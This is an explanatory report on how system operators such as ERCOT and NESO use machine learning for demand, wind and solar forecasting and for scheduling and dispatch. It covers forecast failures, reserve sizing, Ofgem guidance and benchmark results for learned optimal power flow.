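# Governing AI in Electricity Grid Operation and Renewable Energy Forecasting and Dispatch

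## How a grid is balanced and where AI is used

A system operator is the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power from generators to towns and factories. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this job for most of Texas, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) does it for Great Britain. System operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to forecast electricity demand and wind and solar output. Some are also trying it to help schedule power plants and batteries, and researchers have built systems that control equipment directly. Governing this use of AI means deciding what the software may do on its own, who can stop it, and how much testing it needs before anyone relies on it. The answers depend a good deal on which part of the job the AI does, because people have hours to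 review some decisions but no time to review others.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so when someone switches on a kettle, a generator somewhere has to supply the extra power at that instant. Batteries and reservoirs can store energy, but the operator still has to make sure they store and release it at the right moment.

Grid operators monitor the balance between supply and demand by watching frequency. Grids carry alternating current, which changes direction many times a second, and frequency is the number of full cycles per second. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Britain and 60 Hz in North America. *Volta programme*, a set of NESO slides by Ahmadi, lists holding 50 Hz among the tasks of the British control room. Conventional power stations set the frequency through their heavy rotors, which all turn in step. When customers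 draw more power than the turbines put in, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion, so the rotors slow down and frequency drops across the whole grid. Too much generation speeds them up. Equipment tolerates only a narrow band around the normal frequency. If frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage.

Inertia is the resistance of those spinning masses to a change of speed, and it buys time. If a grid with normal frequency f₀ suddenly loses an amount of power ΔP, and its rotors hold kinetic energy E, then frequency at first changes at the rate

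df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

If a 1-gigawatt power station trips (disconnects suddenly and automatically) on a 50 Hz grid whose rotors hold 120 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 120), or about 0.2 Hz per second. If nothing responded, frequency would be a full hertz low in about five seconds, or in half that time with half the inertia.

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, which add no inertia unless engineers design them to imitate it. EDF Energy reports that Britain has fewer and fewer large spinning turbines, which provide inertia. Texas is also well into this shift. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) puts wind at 22.4% and solar at 19.7% of the state grid's installed capacity in summer 2026.

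Operators hold spare generation, storage or flexible demand, known as reserve, to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. Reserve has to cover surpluses as well as shortfalls, because demand can also drop suddenly. Woodfin (2026), in *System Operations Update*, a report to ERCOT's board, counts 12 events in 2025 involving large electronic loads, which cut their consumption quickly when a fault occurs nearby.

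N-1 security is the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single major component. It is needed because a grid can have enough generation but too little line capacity to deliver the power. When a line fails, its flow shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip as well. Texas faced this risk during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. After a large plant in Central Texas tripped, the state still had adequate generation, but exports from South Texas briefly exceeded their limit. Several lines between Houston and San Antonio were so heavily loaded that one more failure would have overloaded them. The local transmission emergency lasted from 9:04 pm on 25 January until 10 am the next day, according to Woodfin. ERCOT brought on extra generators where they were needed, and its dispatch software moved reserve duties elsewhere so that well-placed plants could generate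 more.

### One operating day

The operator starts forecasting demand, wind and solar output up to a week before a given day and updates the forecasts until the last minutes. The most important quantity is net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, because all other sources together have to cover it. ERCOT aims to keep the average error of its day-ahead net load forecast below 4,000 megawatts (MW), and Woodfin reports that it has met this target. A forecast that meets the target can still be wrong by the output of several large power stations.

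The next step, usually taken the day before, is unit commitment, which means deciding which power plants will run. A large steam plant can need many hours to start and may then have to stay on for hours more. The aim is to find the cheapest combination of starts and running hours that covers the forecast, leaves enough reserve and stays within the network's limits. This is hard because each plant is either on or off, so ten plants allow 1,024 combinations for a single hour, and ERCOT has more than 1,460 generating units. Software has perhaps an hour or two to find a good answer, and people have time to question it. Operators also secure part of their reserve at this stage. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, designed its Balancing Reserve service to secure reserve on a firm basis a day ahead.

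Grid operators have fewer choices as real time approaches. British control room engineers generally work up to four hours ahead, according to Modo Energy (2025), and by then they can no longer call on a unit that needs longer notice.

Dispatch sets how much each running plant, battery or flexible load produces or consumes. In Texas the calculation runs about every five minutes. The underlying mathematics is optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest dispatch that respects the physical limits of the network. It needs an accurate picture of the grid, and sensors alone don't provide one, because some readings arrive late, some are wrong and some never come. A state estimator fills the gap. It searches for the set of voltages x across the network that best fits all the measurements together, typically by minimising

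Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a sensor's reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading that the laws of circuits predict for that sensor if x is true, and σᵢ is the sensor's usual error. More accurate sensors get more weight, and a reading inconsistent with those around it stands out as suspect. The sensors and the systems that send commands to switches and generators are part of the grid's operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. A software fault in this technology can therefore move machinery.

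Between dispatches, automatic frequency control keeps the grid balanced. When frequency drops, inertia slows the initial fall. Fast batteries react within about a second, and turbine governors detect the drop and open the valves over the next several seconds. On North American grids, a central computer then sends correction signals every few seconds to bring frequency back to normal. Human operators step in only over the following minutes, calling up slower reserves to free the fast ones. Slower reserves also cover steep but predictable changes. ERCOT, for example, called on its offline reserve four times in November and December 2025, each time between 4:30 and 5 p.m., for up to 1,513 MW.

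If these measures fail, emergency action begins. Protective relays cut off a faulty line in roughly a tenth of a second, and other relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls too low. Operators have minutes, sometimes longer, to tell generators to raise or lower their output, curtail wind and solar plants (order them to produce less than they could), ask large customers to use less power, or, as a last resort, cut power to districts in rotation.

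### Why control rooms want help

The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that balancing instructions in Great Britain rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. It does not give the period for that total, but a month seems likely because *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, counts over 200,000 actions in June 2026.

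But the figure overstates the growth in human work. In the report that the government cites for it, NESO links the tenfold rise to new units and to its own new software. Since April 2021, more than 500 new units have joined the Balancing Mechanism, the market through which NESO pays generators, batteries and others to adjust their output. NESO's Open Balancing Platform, which went live in December 2023, lets an engineer instruct hundreds of batteries and small generators with one command. The platform uses conventional automation. According to NESO's *Balancing Programme Q&A*, an optimisation program works out the cheapest loading for the units, and the platform then creates the instructions and sends them automatically.

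NESO's *Skip rates* reports that the daily number of battery instructions rose by 1,347% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, while the volume of energy they dispatched rose by 425%. The average instruction therefore moved a little over a third as much energy as before. The main burden on engineers is probably the number of options they have to weigh. NESO's skip rate, which measures how often the control room passes over a cheaper option for a more expensive one, was 43% in January 2025, and Dyke puts it at 32% by that December. Some skips are unavoidable because the cheapest battery may be behind a congested line, but NESO accepts that others are avoidable.

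### Where AI enters the day

Most of this AI is machine learning, which Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for Texas, distinguishes from software that follows hard-coded instructions. In training, engineers give a model past examples, such as ten years of weather and demand, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to what happened. The model then tends to do well in conditions similar to those in the examples. Its accuracy can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training data, such as during a colder storm than any in the data or after the addition of a fleet of batteries that didn't exist three years ago, and its output may still look just as certain as before. This difference between training conditions and current ones is called distribution shift.

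Neural networks for short-term demand forecasting were among the first applications of machine learning to power systems, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, which also finds operators still hesitant about going much further. The appeal of AI in unit commitment and dispatch is speed. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists faster optimal power flow as a possible use, because the present calculation takes so long that staff have to limit how many situations they study in real time. NESO's Volta programme is developing machine-learning models for forecasting and dispatch. Conventional controllers still handle automatic frequency control, and ERCOT mentions learned ones only as a possibility for the industry. For emergencies, researchers have concentrated on helping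 people notice problems sooner. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, highlights tools that sort alarms, relieve congested lines and assess whether the grid would stay stable after a fault.

At any of these steps AI can work in one of three modes, which differ in how much they leave to a person:

- **Decision support:** AI informs or advises, and a person decides. A demand forecast on a control room screen is the plainest case.
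- **Co-pilot:** AI works alongside the operator during a task, for example by preparing the next step, and the operator stays in charge of it.
- **Active control:** AI can operate equipment, with or without a person's final approval.

The last category, active control, includes both systems that wait for an engineer's approval before opening a switch and systems that don't. The time available also limits the choice of mode. An engineer can compare tomorrow's demand forecast with two others and overrule it. But when batteries must respond to a frequency drop within a second, nobody has time to consider advice, so any AI that does that job has to act by itself.

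Between late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, about where they were using or considering AI. Its working group then selected five uses for their maturity and the sector's interest in them, including renewable forecasting and visual inspection. The survey answers are now more than three years old.

ERCOT's more detailed 2025 paper describes two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large flexible customers, chiefly cryptocurrency miners. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of several machine-learning methods and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Woodfin's February 2026 slides describe the cryptocurrency model as statistical, so the machine-learning label is loose. Staff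 have used both tools for general awareness since June 2025, which makes them decision support, and ERCOT is still tuning them.

Winter Storm Fern showed the value of the second tool. ERCOT forecast a peak of 84,500 MW for the storm, but demand peaked at 75,922 MW. Oil and gas companies had cut their demand by about 4,200 MW and cryptocurrency miners by about 4,100 MW, and the forecast assumed no such cuts. With the estimated cuts added back, the Monday morning peak comes to 84,558 MW.

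ERCOT is also developing a tool to detect abnormal market prices, most of which it traces to bad input data in the dispatch calculation. The rule-based method it was using in 2025 could leave some of these errors undetected for more than six months. ERCOT (2025) announced a new organisation for data and AI in December 2025. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is now working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, which covers how new plants and loads join the grid. This work is separate from real-time control.

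The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Utilities, the companies that deliver power to customers, use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

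ERCOT has vast archives of operating data, but much of the data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. In its 2025 paper, ERCOT said that fixing this should be the top priority. Few of its staff have a background in machine learning, and the models need continuous tuning because the Texas grid keeps changing, sometimes very fast.

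## How forecasts of wind, solar and demand fail

Unit commitment, reserve and dispatch decisions all start from a forecast, so a forecast error can leave the wrong power plants running many hours later. A fair amount of evidence now shows how well machine learning makes these forecasts and when it fails.

### From weather data to megawatts

A wind or solar forecast starts with an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. Weather centres build this estimate from satellite, radar, balloon and ground-station readings. A conventional weather model then solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, and produces forecast maps of wind, temperature and sunlight for the coming hours and days.

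AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Engineers train a neural network on decades of data to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of such models during the South Asian monsoon, describes two from Google DeepMind. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, while GenCast uses twelve-hour steps and can produce a set of alternative forecasts. Both learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and both use a grid of quarter-degree squares, about 28 km from north to south. Their outputs include wind at 10 metres and temperature, but not sunlight. A system operator needs half-hourly forecasts of sunlight on the panels and wind at the height of a turbine's hub, so forecasters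 still have to fill large gaps.

*Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) describes physics-based models as still the operational standard for short-term forecasts. But the sources it cites for this claim are from 2014 to 2016, and several AI weather models now run in real time.

The next step turns weather into power. Below a turbine's rated wind speed, the power it produces is roughly

P = ½ × ρ × A × C × v³

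where ρ is the density of the air, A the area the blades sweep, C the turbine's efficiency and v the wind speed. Because of the cube, a wind speed 10% above forecast means about 33% more power. Above the rated speed output is flat, and the same error costs nothing. In a storm, at around 25 metres per second, many turbines shut down to protect themselves, and a small error in wind speed can then separate full output from none. Solar output is closer to proportional to sunlight, with a loss of about 0.4% for each degree that the panel heats up beyond 25°C. Machine learning can estimate these relationships from a site's own records and pick up things that the formulas miss, such as a chimney's shadow. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* keeps the weather and plant models apart and checks the weather part against satellite-derived observations, which lets engineers see which part caused a miss.

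Forecasters then add up the forecast output of all the sites, including many thousands of small ones that send no live readings. They forecast demand separately, mainly from temperature, time of day, day of the week and recent consumption. In Britain, NESO forecasts the demand that the transmission grid has to supply, and rooftop panels and small solar farms on local networks reduce that demand. An error in forecasting their output therefore causes an error in the demand forecast.

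A single-number forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Weather centres therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that gives a range of possible outcomes. Power forecasters can convert each member into megawatts and report, for example, the level that net load should exceed only one time in ten. This no longer takes much computing. Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that built a solar forecasting service for NESO, estimated that a national forecast with 50 versions would take around 25 minutes, according to the project record at the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for British network companies.

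### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |yₜ − fₜ|

Here fₜ is the forecast for period t, yₜ is the actual value, and n is the number of periods. NESO scores its demand forecast this way. For every half-hour, it compares actual demand with the forecast it published between 9 and 10 am the day before.

Mean absolute error gives one miss of 4,000 MW the same weight as ten misses of 400 MW, which a control room can absorb far more easily. Suppose a month has 1,440 half-hours. Forecast A is wrong by 300 MW in 1,430 of them and by 4,000 MW in the other ten, while forecast B is wrong by 400 MW every time. A has the lower mean absolute error, at 326 MW to B's 400 MW. But if A's ten big misses are shortfalls, a grid with 1,000 MW of reserve runs short for a total of five hours, whereas B never causes a shortage.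 Root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root, is lower for B, at 400 MW to A's 448 MW.

Probabilistic forecasts need a different score. Pinball loss measures the quality of a forecast level q that the outcome y should stay below with probability τ:

- τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

With τ at 0.9, the pinball loss is 90 points when net load is 100 MW above the forecast level, but only 10 when it is 100 MW below. A forecaster minimizes the average loss by giving a level that net load exceeds 10% of the time. Averaging pinball loss over all values of τ and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use to compare ensembles.

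A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. In a 30-day month of 1,440 half-hours, net load should exceed the level it was given a 90% chance of staying below about 144 times. But a forecast could pass this test even if all 144 of those half-hours fell within three days of fog. Operators therefore need to check calibration separately for different kinds of weather and times of day.

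A low average forecast error can hide large individual errors, as in NESO's wind forecasts in summer 2026. In June the day-ahead error averaged 3.6% of capacity, below the five-year average of 4.6%, but the largest single error was 3.3 GW, according to NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026). For July, NESO (2026) reports a lower average error of 3.2% but a larger maximum of 3.9 GW, on 26 July. The wind farms in the metric never produced more than 13.6 GW that month.

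### What recent evaluations found

Some of the strongest results for AI come from forecasts a few hours ahead, where recent satellite images show approaching clouds. Open Climate Fix ran a live service for NESO that used a neural network for the first six hours and a blend of two models from six to eight. According to the Energy Networks Association's project record, its forecasts over the full eight hours were about 40% better than the two existing forecasts they were compared with. In separate research, the team found that adding weather ensembles improved accuracy by a further 5% and reduced large errors by up to 12%, but it had not yet added them to the live service. Some of the difficulties were ordinary software faults, such as small pieces of code that broke on 29 February and a bug that made results depend on how many processors a computer used.

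The gains can be much smaller a day ahead, when operators have to commit power plants, and they depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) combined five models for solar sites with short, patchy records and compared the result with a simple rule that carries yesterday's output forward and adjusts it for today's sunlight. When the researchers held out random days for testing, the combined model cut daytime RMSE by 31.2%. When they trained it only on past data and tested it on later days, as an operator would have to, the gain shrank to 2.9% and was inconsistent from day to day. Random testing overstates a model's accuracy because the training data include the days on either side of each test day.

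Both figures also relied on weather data from after the event. With weather forecasts made 24 hours ahead, the error rose by 13.1% in the random-day test and by 4.2% in the realistic one. The model still beat the baseline, but buyers of forecasting products should ask which of these tests produced the advertised accuracy.

AI weather models have a similar problem. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that WeatherBench 2, a widely used benchmark, includes runs of the AI models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5. Operators could not run the models this way, because ERA5 is not available in real time. The benchmark also has separate runs that start from ECMWF's live data, which are the ones relevant to a control room.

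*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports a test much closer to live use. From 1 July to 11 August 2026, Google's new model beat AIFS ENS, ECMWF's own AI ensemble, by about 10% on upper-level variables in the first week of the forecast. At weather stations, its wind speed forecasts had a CRPS 5% better than those of the models it was compared with. However, the test covered only six weeks of summer, so it included no winter storms, and weather stations measure wind well below turbine hub height.

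*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that operational AI models improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near tropical cyclones than they did worldwide. Earlier research had raised the worry that AI models would do worst in extreme weather, but this result shows that they don't always fail in it. Cyclones are large, though, and forecasting a bank of fog over a few solar farms is a very different problem.

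### Britain's bad June

In June 2026, NESO's day-ahead demand forecast error averaged 922 MW, compared with a five-year June average of 546 MW. The largest error was 4.6 GW, between 4:00 and 4:30 pm on 8 June. Demand never rose above 31.7 GW that month, so the error was at least 14% of demand at the time.

Record heat arrived in the second half of the month, with a provisional high of 37.7°C. NESO reports that its existing tools and its AI models both adjusted poorly. This was distribution shift, since none of them had data from a British June that hot. People used electricity differently, and solar panels also seemed to perform differently in the heat. The average error was largest on Saturday 27 June, at 1,601 MW, which NESO attributes to both solar forecast errors and changes in behaviour.

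But record temperatures can't explain all of the month's errors, and broken cloud looks like at least as big a problem. The 4.6 GW miss came in the first two weeks, when the weather was cloudy, wet and fairly cool. One day in the same two weeks had an average error of 1,401 MW, which NESO attributes to solar. NESO's new solar models do well under a clear or fully overcast sky and less well when conditions change.

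NESO issued two electricity margin notices, which warn the market that spare capacity is tighter than usual, on 24 and 26 June. NESO says that the heatwave was the major factor and that the system ran reliably. However, its July report withheld June's security figures while two inquiries were under way. One is an external investigation into whistleblower allegations about decisions and record-keeping in NESO. The other is an analysis of the week's events that Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, ordered NESO to carry out. So it is too early to say how much the forecast errors added to the strain.

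July was little better, with an average demand forecast error of 813 MW against a five-year average of 525 MW. This time, IT problems while NESO was migrating its systems were part of the cause. One demand forecast and four wind forecasts came out late or not at all. The migration also delayed new machine-learning demand models, which NESO then expected to release in the third quarter of 2026.

Watt-Logic, an energy consultancy, calculates that Britain's average day-ahead demand error rose from around 600 MW in the early years of its data to 800 MW in the first half of 2026. The largest error relative to demand was 27%, on Saturday 13 June, the day of June's lowest demand (13.1 GW). Elia (2026), the Belgian system operator, warns that on a sunny weekend afternoon with low consumption, the grid may already be unable to use or export all its solar power. More sunshine than forecast then adds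 to a surplus that operators have few ways to remove. ElCom, the Swiss electricity regulator, found that forecasts for weekends and holidays were unusually bad in 2025, because companies prepare them earlier and find them harder to correct.

### Where the errors come from

Sudden changes in output, known as ramps, are hard to forecast mainly because of their timing. Suppose a weather front will raise wind output from 2 GW to 8 GW within an hour, and the forecast predicts the right increase but an hour late. The forecast total for the day is nearly correct, but at times the forecast is wrong by as much as 6 GW. Training can make this worse. A model that minimises average error learns to spread an uncertain ramp over several hours, because a gentle slope scores better than a steep one at the wrong time. The operator then sees a gradual change that will almost certainly not happen. Forecasts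 can also change a great deal as the day approaches. Swissgrid's *PV forecasting* shows that its solar forecasts for 24 November 2025 differed greatly between the version from 18 November and later ones.

Fog and snow can cause large errors in otherwise accurate solar forecasts. Low fog may fill a valley much narrower than a weather model's 28 km grid squares, and solar output depends heavily on whether the fog clears at 9 am or noon. Panels covered in snow produce almost nothing, even when the sky is clear and the forecast of sunlight is accurate. Both events are rare in any one site's training data but affect many sites at once.

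Rooftop solar is hard to forecast because operators rarely measure it directly. They observe only the demand that remains after households have used their own power, and they estimate solar output from records of installed panels, which lag behind construction. If a model assumes 20 GW of panels when there are 21 GW, its solar forecast will be 700 MW too low at 70% output, even with a perfect weather forecast. ElCom names poor solar data and forecasts, together with rapid building, as a central cause of Switzerland's imbalances in 2025. The figures that forecasters treat as actual output are also estimates. Open Climate Fix found that the standard estimate of Britain's national solar output did not equal the sum of the same provider's regional estimates, so it built a separate national model.

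Curtailment corrupts the data used to train forecasting models. The meter at a curtailed wind farm records low output, so a model trained only on meter and weather data will learn that strong wind sometimes produces little power. In March 2026, operators curtailed about 1.47 TWh of British wind and 7.1 TWh reached the grid, according to NESO (2026), so roughly a sixth of the available wind energy was missing from the meters. Much of the curtailment was in Scotland, where strong winds often coincide with congested lines. Solar forecasters have the same problem. An expert quoted in PV Tech's *Solar needs high-resolution data to manage weather and grid curtailments, says expert* warns that unlabelled curtailment will look like a forecasting error.

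The remedy is to record the power a site could have produced as well as what it delivered, or to leave out the affected periods. For each half-hour, NESO's wind metric leaves out any site instructed to change its output. This is fair to the forecasters, but the published average therefore tends to omit windy sites behind congested lines, where control rooms face some of their hardest decisions.

New loads present the opposite problem because they have no history. A data centre can add hundreds of megawatts at one point on the grid, and its consumption depends less on weather than on computing work and sometimes prices. Some large customers also cut consumption at short notice, as they did during Winter Storm Fern. ERCOT has suggested that machine learning could use meter data to identify how customers respond to prices. That should work for customers who have reacted to high prices before,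 but it can't help much with a data centre that opened last month. One-off events are easier to forecast when the date is known. NESO reports that the 2026 World Cup visibly changed British demand at half-time and full-time but had little effect on forecast accuracy.

### Why reserves can fall short

Operators often hope that errors in different places will cancel out. How far they do depends on what the errors have in common. Take ten areas with 1.2 GW of solar each, and suppose the forecast error in each follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 96 MW. If every pair of areas has the same correlation r, the standard deviation of the total error is

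96 × √(10 + 90r)

For a reserve that covers 99% of shortfalls, the operator multiplies this by about 2.33.

| Correlation between areas | Standard deviation of total error | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors are independent) | 304 MW | about 710 MW |
| 0.3 | 584 MW | about 1,360 MW |
| 1 (all areas err together) | 960 MW | about 2,240 MW |

Even a modest correlation between areas nearly doubles the reserve. If fog lingers over the whole region and output falls short by 30% of capacity, the shortfall is 3.6 GW, well beyond any reserve in the table. Under a bell curve, a miss this large should happen in about one hour in 11,000 if all areas err together, and practically never if they err independently. But the curve describes ordinary errors, not fog over ten areas, so an operator who fits one to a few mild years will underestimate the risk of such a shortfall.

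Forecasts that use the same weather model can share its errors. If the model predicts that fog will clear two hours earlier than it does, all ten area forecasts will be too high, even if ten different companies converted the weather forecast into megawatts. Switching to several AI weather models may help less than expected, because the models can share training data or starting conditions. GraphCast and GenCast were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) started six AI models from the same ERA5 data, while the American physics-based model it compared them with used its own starting state. In live use, the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather start from the same ECMWF analysis as ECMWF's own physics-based model. If that analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, all three forecasts could be wrong, and errors from a falsified weather feed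 would spread in the same way.

Forecasters respond to these failures in two main ways. One is to blend models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Averaging two equally good forecasts cuts the typical error by 19% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, but by less than 3% if the correlation is 0.9. The number of models in a blend therefore matters less than whether they use different observations, starting states and methods. ERCOT's tools for batteries and large loads average seven machine-learning methods, which protects against errors specific to any one method but not against bad data that all seven share.

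The other response is to vary reserves with conditions. Holding 2,240 MW every day would be wasteful if most days need a third of that. ERCOT already rates the risk two days ahead. Its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) for 10 September rated the peak-hour risks from wind and solar as medium, at 1,500 to 3,000 MW each, but the risk for net load as high, at more than 4,000 MW, because the errors can add up. For 1 August, ERCOT rated the wind risk low and the solar risk high. Open Climate Fix has also run probabilistic solar forecasts on past data for a NESO reserve project.

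*Getting Brighter* (2026), a study of solar growth, found that improving day-ahead solar forecasts reduced the reserve needed for forecast errors by 30%. It also found that gas plants with flexible schedules could partly replace better forecasts. Variable reserves are risky because the model can underestimate its own uncertainty. If its training data includes no June days at 37°C, it may still give a narrow range for one, and the operator would then cut reserve when it was needed. A fixed minimum reserve would limit that risk at some cost.

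### What Ofgem asks of AI forecasting

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (May 2026) includes a case example on forecasting. According to the example, AI can complement existing models, but both have limits in accuracy and certainty. Energy companies should work out how accurate a forecast needs to be, what biases it may have and whether the data are good enough. They should also assess the likelihood and consequences of each kind of failure, keep controls in place throughout the model's life, and be able to explain the method and the main factors behind a prediction.

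Ofgem asks companies to consider whether AI is the right choice, and suggests combining several methods. A company might use AI only in certain conditions, or run it alongside a conventional model and use one to help explain the other. Ofgem also suggests using independent or conventional systems to spot drift, the gradual loss of accuracy while a model is in use.

All this is good practice that adds to existing licence duties, and the forecasting example doesn't set a maximum error or prescribe a score. That flexibility makes sense, because a 500 MW error matters much more on some grids and days than on others. But it also lets a company report a good monthly average without disclosing how its forecasts did in the worst hours. Under EU law, the first question is instead whether a forecasting tool counts as a safety component.

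Running old and new models together is sensible, but it was not enough in June 2026, when NESO's existing tools and AI models struggled at the same time. A second opinion has to come from a different kind of source to be useful. *The reality of power system operation* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korea's system operator responded to difficulties with unseen rooftop solar in spring 2025 in part by recruiting specialist meteorologists to watch the weather for the grid around the clock.

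## Machine learning in scheduling and dispatch

Once an operator has a forecast, software calculates which plants should run and how much each should produce. Conventional solvers already do this reliably. Machine learning could do it faster, but most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests on model power grids.

### The dispatch problem

If plant i costs cᵢ per megawatt-hour and produces pᵢ megawatts, the dispatch problem is to choose all the outputs so as to

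minimise Σ cᵢ pᵢ

subject to these constraints:

- Power balance: total generation equals total demand, Σ pᵢ = Σ dₙ
- Generator limits: each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output, pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ
- Line limits: the flow on each line stays within its rating, |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ

Here dₙ is the demand at bus n. A bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect. Power spreads over all the available paths, so each plant affects many lines. The usual simplification, called DC optimal power flow, treats the flow on a line as a weighted sum of what enters and leaves the grid at each bus:

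fₗ = Σ Hₗₙ (gₙ − dₙ)

where gₙ is the generation at bus n and Hₗₙ is the fraction of an extra megawatt fed in at bus n that ends up on line l. Because these equations are linear, a solver can find the cheapest dispatch and prove that nothing cheaper exists.

N-1 security adds another limit for each line l and each possible failure of another line k:

|fₗ + Ψₗₖ fₖ| ≤ Eₗ

Ψₗₖ is the fraction of the failed line's flow that shifts onto line l, and Eₗ is the emergency rating of line l. A network of 2,000 buses has about 23 million of these constraints, according to *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026). Usually only a few bind, meaning the best dispatch sits exactly at their limits. Unit commitment adds on-or-off choices to the problem.

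### Why a low cost can be a bad sign

In a simple example, a plant at A costs 20 per MWh and a plant at B costs 60. Demand at B is 300 MW, and the line from A to B carries at most 200 MW. The correct dispatch uses the cheaper plant until the line is full, so A produces 200 MW and B produces 100 MW, at a total cost of 10,000 an hour.

Now suppose a learned model assigns 206 MW to A and 94 MW to B. Supply still equals demand and the cost falls to 9,760 an hour, but the line carries 3% more than its limit. If the model is scored on cost alone, it will appear to beat the true optimum by 2.4%, even though all of the saving comes from the overload.

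The same thing happens on larger networks. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared learned methods on standard test networks. On a 300-bus DC network, plain linear regression produced dispatches that cost on average 0.003% less than the optimum but broke network limits. Errors at different plants can cancel out in the total cost while still overloading particular lines.

### Three ways to use a learned model

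The safest option is a warm start, which uses the model's output as the starting point for a conventional solver. The solver still enforces every constraint it was given, so a poor starting point mostly wastes time. The gains are modest for this field. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, put the speed-ups in earlier work at 2 to 25 times. A review, *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), describes a related method for solvers that split a grid into parts. A neural network predicted the values on which the parts must agree, and the solver converged six times faster on systems of up to 6,700 buses.

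Warm starts look most useful in unit commitment, where a solver can run out of time. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), the solver hit its time limit on 42% of test cases when it had no starting schedule. The researchers also tried fixing some of the model's decisions, which shrinks the search but stops the solver from correcting them. In a pilot on 20 cases, fixing the decisions to run plants raised costs by 1.6% on average, so in the main test they fixed only decisions to leave plants off. This also carries a risk, since a plant wrongly left off may not be able to start in time. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) reports significant speed gains on a model of the Irish system, but it assumed perfect forecasts and left out the transmission network.

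A model can also predict which constraints will bind, so the solver can skip the rest. This is riskier, because the solver will not enforce a constraint that the model leaves out. If the model dropped the line limit in the two-plant example, the solver would take all 300 MW from A (if A is large enough), at a cost of 6,000 an hour, and overload the line by 50%. The remedy is to check the answer against the full list of constraints, which is much quicker than finding a dispatch, then add any constraints it breaks and solve again.

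Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tested this approach on a 500-bus network with N-1 constraints. Solving the full problem took about 173 seconds, while running their model and solving the reduced problem took 2.15 milliseconds, about 80,000 times faster. Before repair, 4.6% of the solutions violated a limit. They then tried enforcing every constraint that had been binding anywhere in the training data, which requires no machine learning. This took 2.22 milliseconds and violated no limits in 3,000 test cases.

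The fixed list does so well because it is short, with a median of five constraints across 43 networks, and because an extra constraint that doesn't bind has no effect on the answer. Most of the advertised speed-up therefore comes from solving a smaller problem, and very little from the learning. Klamkin and colleagues similarly made their conventional solver about 250 times faster on their largest network by adding line limits only when an answer broke them.

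A fixed list of binding constraints can fail when the network changes. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi took one component at a time out of service on a 118-bus network, and new configurations kept making new constraints bind. Even a list of every constraint that had bound in one group of configurations missed at least one in 16.9% of new configurations. The problem almost disappeared on a 2,000-bus network, but an operator would have to check whether the same is true of its own grid.

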